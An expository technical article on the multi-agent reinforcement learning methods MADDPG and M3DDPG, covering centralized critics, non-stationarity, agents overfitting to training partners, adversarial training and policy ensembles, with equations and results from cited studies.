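# MADDPG, M3DDPG and adversarial training for multi-agent deep reinforcement learning

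## What can go wrong when agents trained together meet changed opponents?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots dividing up a job or players in a game, learn at once in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for training such agents together. Agents that learned together often do well with each other and badly with anyone else. To address this weakness, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended MADDPG to M3DDPG (minimax MADDPG),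 which trains each agent as if the others shifted their actions to hurt it.

### Markov games

The usual model for this setting is the partially observable Markov game, which has N agents and a set of states. At each time step, agent i receives a private observation $o_i$, which contains some of the information in the state s, and picks an action $a_i$. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent then receives its own reward $r_i$. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or conflict.

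An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A stochastic policy $\pi_i$ assigns each action a probability given the observation, while a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ maps the observation straight to one action. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected return, the sum of its rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T_{\text{end}}} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

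The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.95, so that a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. The action-value function, or Q function, gives the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation, in which s′ and a′ are the next state and action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right]$$

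The policies in Lowe and colleagues' experiments use only the current observation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls such policies reactive and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history of observations. A reactive agent has no record of an opponent's earlier moves, so it cannot use them to recognize that the opponent is unfamiliar.

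### The test tasks

Most experiments on MADDPG and M3DDPG take place in the particle world, a simulated plane on which agents move among landmarks and, in some tasks, broadcast messages. Lowe and colleagues used six tasks, two of them purely cooperative. In cooperative communication, a speaker observes the colour of the target landmark and a listener has to go there. The listener observes all the landmarks but not which one is the target, so the speaker must learn to signal the colour. In cooperative navigation, a group of agents has to cover a set of landmarks, ideally with one agent at each, and loses reward for collisions.

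The other four tasks involve conflict. In keep-away, agents try to reach a target landmark while adversaries, who must infer the target from the agents' movements, push them off it. In physical deception, several cooperating agents face one adversary. The agents earn reward when any one of them is near the target and lose reward when the adversary is near it. Since the adversary cannot observe which landmark is the target, the agents do best to spread out over all of them. In predator-prey, slower predators chase a faster prey around obstacles and gain reward for each collision with it. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message that Eve also receives. Alice and Bob share a random key and lose reward to the extent that Eve reconstructs the message.

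Several later studies instead use StarCraft micromanagement tasks, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle and the team wins or loses together.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for any other agent, friendly or hostile. In this sense, an opponent perturbation is any difference between how the other agents act in training and at test time.

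### How DDPG trains a single agent

MADDPG builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a single-agent algorithm that *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced for continuous actions such as forces and steering angles. Older methods based on the Q function search over all actions at every step to find the one with the highest Q value. Dividing a continuous action into a few discrete levels does not help much, because an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

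DDPG avoids the search by training two neural networks. The actor μ chooses the action, and the critic Q estimates the return that follows from a state and an action. Because the critic is differentiable, it supplies a direction in which to change the action. The deterministic policy gradient passes that direction on to the actor's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\, \mu(s)\,\right]$$

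The first factor is the change in action that would raise the critic's estimate fastest. The second is how the parameters affect the action. M3DDPG later uses a gradient like the first factor, but takes it with respect to the other agents' actions to find changes that lower the estimate.

One round of DDPG runs as follows.

1. The agent acts according to μ(s) plus random noise, which makes it explore.
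2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes for each transition a target value $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$.
4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.
5. It adjusts the actor along the gradient above.
6. It moves the target networks Q′ and μ′ a small fraction τ of the way towards the current Q and μ.

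The replay buffer breaks up the correlation between successive experiences and lets the agent learn from each one many times. Without the target networks, the critic would be trained toward a target computed from its own changing output, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very poorly in many environments. Both devices rely on the assumption that a transition recorded some time ago still describes how the world behaves.

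### A moving target during training

That assumption fails when several agents learn at once. Suppose that each agent runs its own copy of DDPG and treats the others as part of its environment. The probability of the next state, as agent i experiences it, is then an average over what the others might do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

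Here the subscript −i stands for all agents except i, and an integral replaces the sum when actions are continuous. The environment's dynamics, T, stay fixed, but the left-hand side changes each time the other agents update their policies. This is non-stationarity, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes as a shift in an agent's effective dynamics while the environment itself stays the same.

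The replay buffer becomes outdated as it fills with transitions produced by policies the other agents no longer use. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that an agent's best response also changes whenever another agent updates its policy, and that this effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. In the worst case, according to *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another.

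The learning signal also gets weaker as agents are added. Lowe and colleagues consider N agents that each choose between two actions at random and earn a reward only if all of them pick action 1. A gradient estimate from a single sample points in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, about one in a thousand for ten agents, and is otherwise zero. They admit the example is artificial, but it shows why an agent that ignores its partners' actions has trouble telling whether its own action was good.

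MADDPG addresses both difficulties with a centralized critic, which takes every agent's actions as input during training. The next state does not depend on the agents' policies once all their actions are known.

### Policies fitted to their training partners

Once training has settled, the engineers freeze the policies and discard the critics. The agents can still fail, because each has learned what works with the partners and opponents it trained with.

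In a small example game, two predators hunt a prey, and each can either help surround it or guard an exit. Surrounding works only if both do it. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one predator's payoff.

| | Partner surrounds | Partner guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator surrounds** | 10 | 0 |
| **Predator guards** | 6 | 5 |

If the two predators learn together and settle on surrounding, each earns 10 and neither gains by switching alone, so training looks successful by every measure available at that stage. If the partner is then replaced with one that guards, the first predator's payoff drops to 0. A predator that had learned to guard would have earned at least 5 with either partner. The minimax objective selects guarding because it maximizes the agent's return under the most harmful choices available to the others.

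With the original partner, the safe choice of guarding earns 6 instead of 10, a loss in nominal performance, which is the return when nothing is perturbed. Whether to accept that loss depends on how likely the partner is to change. If the partner surrounds with probability p, surrounding earns 10p on average and guarding earns 5 + p, so surrounding is better when p is above 5/9. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues raise a similar question, asking whether a predator should optimize against one prey strategy or learn a more robust response to a whole class of them, and whether it should assume that the prey is trying to minimize the predator's reward.

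Agents trained together can fail with new partners even when those partners are cooperative and equally skilled. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had two agents choose among ten levers. Nine levers were worth 1 point and one was worth 0.9, but the agents scored only if both chose the same lever. Pairs that trained together learned to agree on a 1-point lever. When agents were paired with partners from separate training runs, they failed entirely to coordinate, because each original pair had settled on its lever arbitrarily.

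Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives this as the reason agents that train only against themselves have done so well at chess, Go and poker. The exception is of little help in the particle-world tasks, because most have more than two agents and nothing guarantees that training reaches an optimal policy. Lowe and colleagues warned that agents in competitive tasks can become strong by overfitting to their competitors, and that the resulting policies may fail when the competitors change strategy.

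How much performance agents lose when they meet unfamiliar agents depends heavily on the task. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran the same training several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag on the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged a joint return of 30.44, while mixed pairs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, where each agent saw a smaller share of the map, the loss was 72%. In an apple-gathering game it was only 0.3%, presumably because the players had no need to coordinate. These agents learned independently, so the results don't show whether a centralized critic would have protected them.

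In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three MADDPG agents on cooperative navigation and found that each developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. The researchers then placed each agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. When landmark 3 was free, agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes, but when either of the others was free, the rate fell to 5% or 2%. The three agents trained together had managed 48%. Other runs showed a similar pattern. The scripted partners were predictable and did not obstruct the trained agent, so the failure came from the trained agent itself, which had learned to go to particular landmarks instead of looking for the free one.

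Later comparisons of training methods use a similar test called cross-play, in which agents trained with one method play against agents trained with another. This reveals when agents have become fitted to the opponents they trained with, but it covers only the opponents the experimenters chose.

### Four things that can change

Other agents are only one source of trouble after training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test environments, sorts disturbances by where they enter: the state an agent observes, the reward it observes, the action it carries out, or the environment itself. With several agents, disturbances can conveniently be divided into four kinds.

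| What changes | Formally | Example in predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's policy or actions | $\pi_j$ or $a_j$ | The prey doubles back where it used to run straight |
| An agent's observations | $o_i$ | A sensor reports the prey in the wrong place |
| The rewards | $r_i$ | The training signal counts collisions that never happened |
| The dynamics | T | The predators are heavier than in training |

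The kinds overlap, but they are not the same problem. As the formula for $P_i$ above shows, a changed opponent amounts to changed dynamics from agent i's standpoint, but the change is limited to effects that the other agents' actions can produce. The prey cannot make the predators heavier, for example. False observations corrupt the policy's input without changing the world, so an agent may respond correctly to a situation that does not exist. Reward errors do harm only during learning, because a frozen policy does not take rewards as input.

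A policy that is robust to one kind of disturbance may not be robust to another. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers usually design robust policies for a single kind. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), single-agent work has focused mostly on false observations and less on disturbed actions.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another. It reports 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control, which exposed trained teams to 13 disturbances of observations, actions and dynamics. A team's robustness to one disturbance predicted its robustness to another of the same kind much better than its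 robustness to a different kind. For example, teams trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions than teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, the other two algorithms in the study, but worse with disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the exploration noise it adds to its actions throughout training. Their main experiments used teams trained without any defence and did not disturb the rewards. The results are a good reason to test each kind of disturbance separately, but they do not rule out a defence that covers several.

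### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares an agent for disturbances by deliberately exposing it to harmful ones during training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general form for reinforcement learning, in which an attacker with its own objective perturbs the situations that the learning agent, or protagonist, encounters, and the protagonist learns in the environment under attack. Versions differ in what the attacker may change, by how much, and how it finds the most harmful change.

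The technique that inspired M3DDPG comes from image classification, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described it in 2014. A classifier with parameters θ has a loss f(x; y) that measures its error on an image x with correct label y. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Adversarial training, as Li, Wu and colleagues summarize it, minimizes the loss on the worst image within a distance α of the original:

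$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \alpha} f_\theta(x+\varepsilon;\, y)\right]$$

Finding the exact maximum for every image would take too much computation. A faster method treats the loss as linear near the image x. Under this approximation, the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so the worst shift of length α is a single step in that direction. For example, if an image has two pixels, the gradient of the loss is (3, −4) and α is 0.1, then the worst shift is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.5. This method adds one gradient computation to each training step.

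The weak point is the assumption that the loss has a constant slope. This works well when the perturbation size α is small, but less well as α grows, because the true loss is curved and a step along the gradient may miss the worst case. The perturbation therefore has to be large enough to matter but small enough that the gradient still points reasonably close to the worst case.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead trained the attacker. An adversary applies forces to chosen parts of a single simulated robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two, starting with the robot, and improves each one's policy for some iterations while the other's stays fixed. Both have to keep learning because a robot facing a fixed adversary could overfit to it,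 much as MADDPG agents overfit to their partners.

The forces stand in for errors in the simulator. Higher friction on a real floor, for example, acts like an extra force at the point of contact, so a robot that withstands well-aimed pushes should also cope with a floor that differs from the simulated one. The researchers trained 50 policies per task with an adversary, using different random seeds, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. Even with no disturbance, the adversarially trained policies got higher average reward in four of five tasks and tied on the fifth, an easy one. They also performed better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

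Another test froze the agents and trained an adversary to lower their return. Later studies call such an adversary a trained attacker. The adversarially trained robots did better here too, but they had practised against this type of adversary. The results with changed mass and friction are more informative because training had included no such changes.

The adversary's strength has the same role as α does for images. An adversary that can apply no force gives ordinary training, while one that can apply too much can always stop the robot from doing its task, which makes learning unstable. A learned adversary can also plan, pushing now so that the robot falls several steps later. A single gradient step on one input cannot do this, but a learned adversary needs its own training process. In a Markov game, the other agents can supply the disturbance, so no outside force is needed. M3DDPG perturbs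 their actions with one gradient step, which takes less computation than training an adversary.

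## How does MADDPG work, and how robust are its agents?

MADDPG gives every agent its own DDPG actor and critic, but agent i's critic, $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, estimates that agent's return from the actions of all N agents and $\mathbf{x}$, which in the simplest case is the list of everyone's observations. The actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ still receives only agent i's own observation, so it can run alone after training. This arrangement is usually called centralized training with decentralized execution.

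Each agent needs its own critic because the agents may have different rewards. In predator-prey, a collision rewards the predator and penalizes the prey, so a single estimate of the return would not work for both. COMA, which another group developed at the same time, trains one centralized critic for all agents. This suits teams with a common reward.

### One training step

1. Each agent takes the action $\mu_i(o_i)$ plus exploration noise, and the environment moves to its next state.
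2. The training program stores the joint transition $(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N, r_1, \dots, r_N, \mathbf{x}')$ in a replay buffer.
3. For agent i, the program draws a random batch of transitions. The target actors of all N agents choose the next actions, and agent i's target critic evaluates them to give the target value y.
4. The program adjusts agent i's critic to bring its estimate closer to y.
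5. It adjusts agent i's actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for every agent, it moves all the target networks a small fraction towards the current ones.

Step 4 minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N')\big|_{a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k')}$$

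and step 5 follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\right]$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The second formula is DDPG's, except that the critic's gradient in agent i's action depends on what the other agents did. Suppose two agents push a box with forces that should add up to 1, and agent 1's critic has learned $Q_1 = -(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$. Agent 1 currently pushes with force 0.5. In a transition where agent 2 pushed with 0.2, the gradient in $a_1$ is 0.6, so agent 1 learns to push harder. Where agent 2 pushed with 0.8, the gradient is −0.6, so agent 1 learns to ease off. If both cases are equally common, a critic without $a_2$ as an input would average them, and its gradient would be zero.

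The example also shows a weakness. In step 5, the program recomputes only agent i's action with the current policy and takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. If agent 2 used to push with 0.2 but now always pushes with 0.8, the old transitions still train agent 1 to push harder, which is now wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this stale replay among MADDPG's problems, along with overfitting of the critic. A later method, FACMAC, removes the stale replay problem by recomputing every agent's action with its current policy during the actor update. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) tried a simpler remedy, sampling recent transitions more often than old ones. This variant learned at about the same pace as standard MADDPG at first and then overtook it.

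### A stationary environment for the critic, but not a robust policy

If agents learn independently, a stored transition becomes misleading once the others change their policies. Supplying all the actions solves that problem, because the policies then have no further influence on the next state:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_N')$$

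This holds for any two sets of policies π and π′. A transition from early in training is therefore still a correct sample of how the environment responds to those actions, and the critic can keep learning from it.

However, the equation covers only a single step. The return also depends on how all the agents act afterwards, which is why the target y uses the actions that the target actors would choose now. Although MADDPG makes the recorded data stationary, the correct value of $Q_i$ still changes as the policies change, and the critic must be updated to track it.

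None of this makes the final policy robust, either. By the end of training in the box example, agent 2 might always push with 0.8 and agent 1 with 0.2, which is perfect for that pair. If a new partner pushes with only 0.2, the total is 0.4 and the box hardly moves. Agent 1's critic could have shown that 0.8 was the right reply, if it had learned from enough varied data, but the engineers discarded it after training. The actor must choose before it can observe the partner's push, and it has learned only the reply that suited its old partner. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) likewise notes that a centralized critic steadies MADDPG's training, but the policies can still be brittle when other agents change. M3DDPG later uses the critic during training to find which actions by the other agents would hurt most.

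### Does the centralized critic give a better learning signal?

Lowe and colleagues also argue that a centralized critic makes the actor's updates less noisy. They support this with a proposition about ordinary policy gradients, which estimate the gradient from sampled rewards. It is the source of the earlier example in which N agents must all pick action 1, and a single sample points the right way with probability 0.5ᴺ. If agent i picks action 1 with probability $\theta_i = 0.5$ and action 0 otherwise, and the sample's reward is R, its estimated gradient is

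$$\hat{g}_i = R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i} - \frac{1 - a_i}{1 - \theta_i}\right)$$

With a reward of 1 for success, every agent's estimate is 2 when all of them pick action 1 and zero otherwise. The estimate's variance shrinks as the number of agents grows, but its average shrinks faster, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation falls from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

The proposition misstates the reward used in its proof. It rewards the agents whenever they all agree, on either 1 or 0, while the proof rewards only agreement on 1. Under the stated reward, the gradient terms for agreeing on 1 and agreeing on 0 cancel when every $\theta_i$ is 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and there is no correct direction to step in. The figure of 0.5ᴺ holds for the reward in the proof.

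A centralized critic helps only after the agents have found the rewarded combination of actions, which random exploration still reaches only once in 2ᴺ tries on average. The successful transition stays in the buffer, and the critic can learn that the reward came from all the actions together, so it does not attribute one agent's mistake to another.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes the actor's updates less noisy. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an actor cannot observe its partners' current actions, so it has to average over them. A decentralized critic has already done that averaging, whereas a centralized critic leaves it to sampling in the actor's updates, which often makes them noisier. In the box example, gradients of 0.6 and −0.6 average to the right answer, but each one alone pushes the actor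 the wrong way. Amato writes that centralized and decentralized critics are theoretically equivalent for cooperative teams under mild assumptions, and that they often perform similarly in experiments. The centralized critic's advantage is that its estimates remain more stable when the other agents change their policies.

### Inferring the other agents' policies

The target y in step 3 requires every agent's target policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* notes that in MADDPG's default setting each agent has direct access to the others' policies. Lowe and colleagues consider this reasonable in a simulation, but they also offer a version that does without it. Agent i keeps an approximation $\hat{\mu}_i^j$ of agent j's policy and trains it to minimize

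$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i^j) = -\mathbb{E}_{o_j, a_j}\left[\log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j)\right]$$

The first term favours approximations that give high probability to the actions agent j took. The second term, the entropy H, discourages overconfidence because it is larger when the approximation spreads probability over more actions. The entropy's weight λ was only 0.001 in the experiments. Before each critic update, the program takes one gradient step on this loss with agent j's latest samples. It then computes y with the approximate policies in place of the true ones.

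On the cooperative communication task, agents that inferred the other agents' policies reached the same success rate as agents with access to the true policies, and needed little extra training. They did so even though the speaker's model of the listener remained quite far from the listener's real policy. However, this is limited evidence because it comes from one task, and the method still requires the other agents' observations and actions during training.

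Inferred policies do not help against unfamiliar opponents, because they describe the training partners and are used only to train the critic. MADDPG's actors do not infer a new partner's policy while playing with it, though an agent could in principle do so. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* comes closer to this with a pre-trained model that lets agents predict their peers' actions and use the predictions. Its agents learned coordinated behaviour in fewer interactions than standard MADDPG agents.

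### Discrete messages and the Gumbel-Softmax

The actor's update needs the gradient of the critic with respect to the action. That gradient does not exist when the action is a choice from a list, such as the speaker's choice of symbol in cooperative communication. A tiny change in the network either leaves the symbol unchanged or replaces it with another.

Lowe and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation. The speaker's network produces a score $\zeta_m$ for each symbol m. The estimator adds random noise $g_m$ from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the choice random in the right proportions, and converts the results into weights:

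$$\tilde{a}_m = \frac{\exp\big((\zeta_m + g_m)/\eta\big)}{\sum_n \exp\big((\zeta_n + g_n)/\eta\big)}$$

The temperature η controls how soft the choice is, meaning how evenly the weights are spread across the symbols. If the noisy scores for three symbols are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A low temperature brings the weights closer to a choice of one symbol but makes the gradients extreme, while a high temperature gives smoother gradients that are biased because they belong to a softer choice than the one the agent makes. MADDPG uses the "straight-through" variant, in which the agent sends the highest-scoring symbol and training uses the smooth weights only to compute the gradient.

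*Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) examined how much this approximation harms MADDPG's performance. An earlier benchmark study had found that MADDPG did decently in some environments but markedly worse in grid worlds, where all actions are discrete, and had suggested that the estimator's bias might be the cause. Tilbury and colleagues tested four alternatives in nine cooperative grid-world tasks, one of which was simply to lower the temperature. The best was a more recent estimator that replaces the Gumbel noise with two fixed adjustments to the scores, which makes the gradients less variable. It raised returns by up to 55% and sped up learning. At least part of MADDPG's weakness in grid worlds therefore came from the original estimator and not from the centralized critic.

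### The 2017 results

MADDPG had its clearest success in cooperative communication. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the target landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and in 32.0% with DDPG. Four other single-agent methods reached between 13.6% and 24.8%. With the single-agent methods, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest this happened mainly because the learning signal was inconsistent. When the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a correct message.

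The advantage was smaller in cooperative navigation. With three agents, MADDPG teams had 44% fewer collisions per episode than DDPG teams (0.209 against 0.375) and stayed slightly closer to the landmarks. With six agents, MADDPG teams had 14% fewer collisions, and the distances were almost identical.

For the competitive tasks, Lowe and colleagues tested each method against itself and against the other. The table gives success rates in physical deception, where success means getting within a small distance of the target.

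| Cooperating agents | Adversary | Agents' success, 2 agents | Adversary's success, 2 agents | Agents' success, 4 agents | Adversary's success, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

MADDPG agents did better than DDPG agents against both DDPG and MADDPG adversaries. But when two MADDPG agents tried to deceive an adversary, it reached the target in 16.4% of episodes if it had been trained with DDPG and 39.2% if it had been trained with MADDPG. A low success rate for one adversary is therefore weak evidence that the agents can deceive adversaries in general.

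The predator-prey results were more mixed. When the prey was 30% faster than the predators, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. When the prey was twice as fast, catches were rare, and DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 0.298 times per episode, compared with 0.202 for MADDPG predators against the same prey.

It is unclear how far these pairings test robustness. Lowe and colleagues write that they trained the models to convergence before evaluating them, but they do not state whether the two sides of a mixed pair trained together. If they did, the results show which method learns better against a given rival. The results show how agents cope with unfamiliar opponents only if the two sides were first paired at test time.

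### Policy ensembles

To keep agents from overfitting to their competitors, Lowe and colleagues proposed policy ensembles. Each agent trains K different sub-policies, $\mu_i^{(1)}, \dots, \mu_i^{(K)}$, instead of one. At the start of every episode, the program picks one of them at random for each agent, and the agent uses it until the episode ends. The others therefore face a varying opponent and cannot rely on any one of its habits. The objective is the return averaged over the sub-policies:

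$$J_e(\mu_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(\mu_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $J(\mu_i^{(k)})$ is agent i's expected return in the episodes where it uses sub-policy k.

Since different sub-policies are used in different episodes, each has its own replay buffer $\mathcal{D}_i^{(k)}$. Its gradient is given by the formula in step 5, with $\mu_i^{(k)}$ as the actor and a batch from $\mathcal{D}_i^{(k)}$, multiplied by 1/K because each sub-policy is used in one of every K episodes on average.

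The experiments used two sub-policies for predator-prey and three for the other tasks. Lowe and colleagues list the other tasks as keep-away and cooperative navigation, but report results for keep-away and physical deception. To speed up learning, they made all cooperating agents use the same sub-policy in each episode, and did the same for the adversaries. Agents therefore faced varied opponents but did not have to adapt to teammates that varied independently.

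The results below are averages over 1,000 trials. The agents do better when the adversary spends fewer frames at the goal. In predator-prey, the agents are the predators and do better with more collisions.

| Task and measure | Adversary | Single-policy agents | Ensemble agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away, frames adversary occupies goal | Single policy | 7.94 | 7.74 |
| | Ensemble | 8.35 | 8.11 |
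| Physical deception, frames adversary is at goal | Single policy | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| | Ensemble | 5.55 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey, collisions | Single policy | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| | Ensemble | 0.125 | 0.17 |

Ensemble agents did better in all six comparisons, but often only slightly. Against a single-policy adversary, an ensemble reduced the adversary's time at the goal by 2.5% in keep-away and 3.5% in physical deception, and raised the predators' collisions by 5%. Lowe and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. In keep-away, all four scores lie between 7.74 and 8.35 before rescaling, but Lowe and colleagues describe the advantage of ensembles as a large margin, citing a chart that rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

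The larger gains came against ensemble adversaries, which have several sub-policies and are harder to face. In physical deception, an ensemble adversary spent 5.55 frames at the goal against single-policy agents and 4.44 against ensemble agents, or 20% less. In predator-prey, ensemble predators collided with ensemble prey 36% more often than single-policy predators did. These results are the best evidence in the table that ensembles help, but if the ensemble agents had trained against ensemble adversaries, they had already practised against this kind of opponent.

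The objective limits what an ensemble can do because it averages over sub-policies instead of taking the worst case. In the earlier hunting example, surrounding the prey is the better choice when the partner surrounds with probability above 5/9. Suppose a predator trains with a partner that has three sub-policies, two that surround and one that guards. Surrounding earns 6.67 on average and guarding earns 5.67, so the predator still learns to surround and earns nothing with a partner that always guards. It would learn to guard, the safe choice, only if at least two of the three sub-policies guarded. The method doesn't require the sub-policies to differ, and they do so only because they start from different random networks and learn from different episodes.

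*Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) raises the same objection, that ensembles are robust only on average against the policies inside them. Larger ensembles should cover more opponents, but the computation needed for training rises steeply because each sub-policy has to learn against the ensembles of all the other agents. There is also no principled way to choose the ensemble size K without a numerical measure of robustness.

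Tests with opponents from outside the ensemble have given mixed results. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained simulated sumo wrestlers in pools of three policies, and trained three other policies separately by self-play. The best policy from the pool then played 800 games against the best of those trained alone. The pool-trained wrestler won clearly more often with human-shaped bodies, but the two were about equal with four-legged "ant" bodies.

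The most direct test of MADDPG's own ensembles was less favourable. Matiisen and colleagues, whose agents had learned to prefer certain landmarks in cooperative navigation, tried three changes to the training. They then repeated their test with two scripted partners and averaged the results over five training runs.

- Ensembles improved the result for teams that had trained together, but agents still did much worse with scripted partners.
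- Giving all agents the same network made teams much worse with their training partners. Surprisingly, the agents did better with scripted partners than standard MADDPG agents did.
- Shuffling the order of the agents in every episode gave about the same success rate with either kind of partner.

Shuffling works because the order decides where each partner appears in an agent's observation. With a fixed order, an agent can learn that the partner listed first always goes to landmark 1. Shuffling makes that rule useless, so the agent has to watch where each partner is heading. Ensembles keep the order fixed, so their sub-policies can all settle on the same division of the landmarks, which may be why they failed here. Matiisen and colleagues regard shuffling as a partial fix and conclude that agents need a wider range of training partners, though they know of no general way to produce one.

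According to the notes for the public MADDPG code, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the original code for ensembles and inferred policies is a separate download without support. The main code has changed since 2017 and may not reproduce the published results, according to the same notes.

### The cost of a centralized critic

Every critic takes in the observations and actions of all the agents. Lowe and colleagues say this input grows linearly with the number of agents, depending on what **x** contains. In cooperative navigation the input grows faster, because each observation also includes the positions of all the other agents and landmarks. In Matiisen and colleagues' version of the task, each agent has 14 observed values and 5 action values, so a critic for three agents receives 57 numbers. With nine agents and nine landmarks, each critic would receive 387 numbers, and there would be nine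 critics to train.

Lowe and colleagues suggested that a critic might consider only nearby agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) built MADDPG-K, whose critics receive data from only the k nearest agents, in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. With k set to 2, they increased the number of agents from three to nine. MADDPG-K equalled or beat MADDPG in cooperative navigation at every size, with the greatest advantage at five agents, and showed no significant difference in physical deception. It also took less time per episode than MADDPG as the number of agents grew, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect that with enough agents, standard MADDPG would eventually do better because MADDPG-K's critics lack information about the other agents. They did not test the agents with unfamiliar partners.

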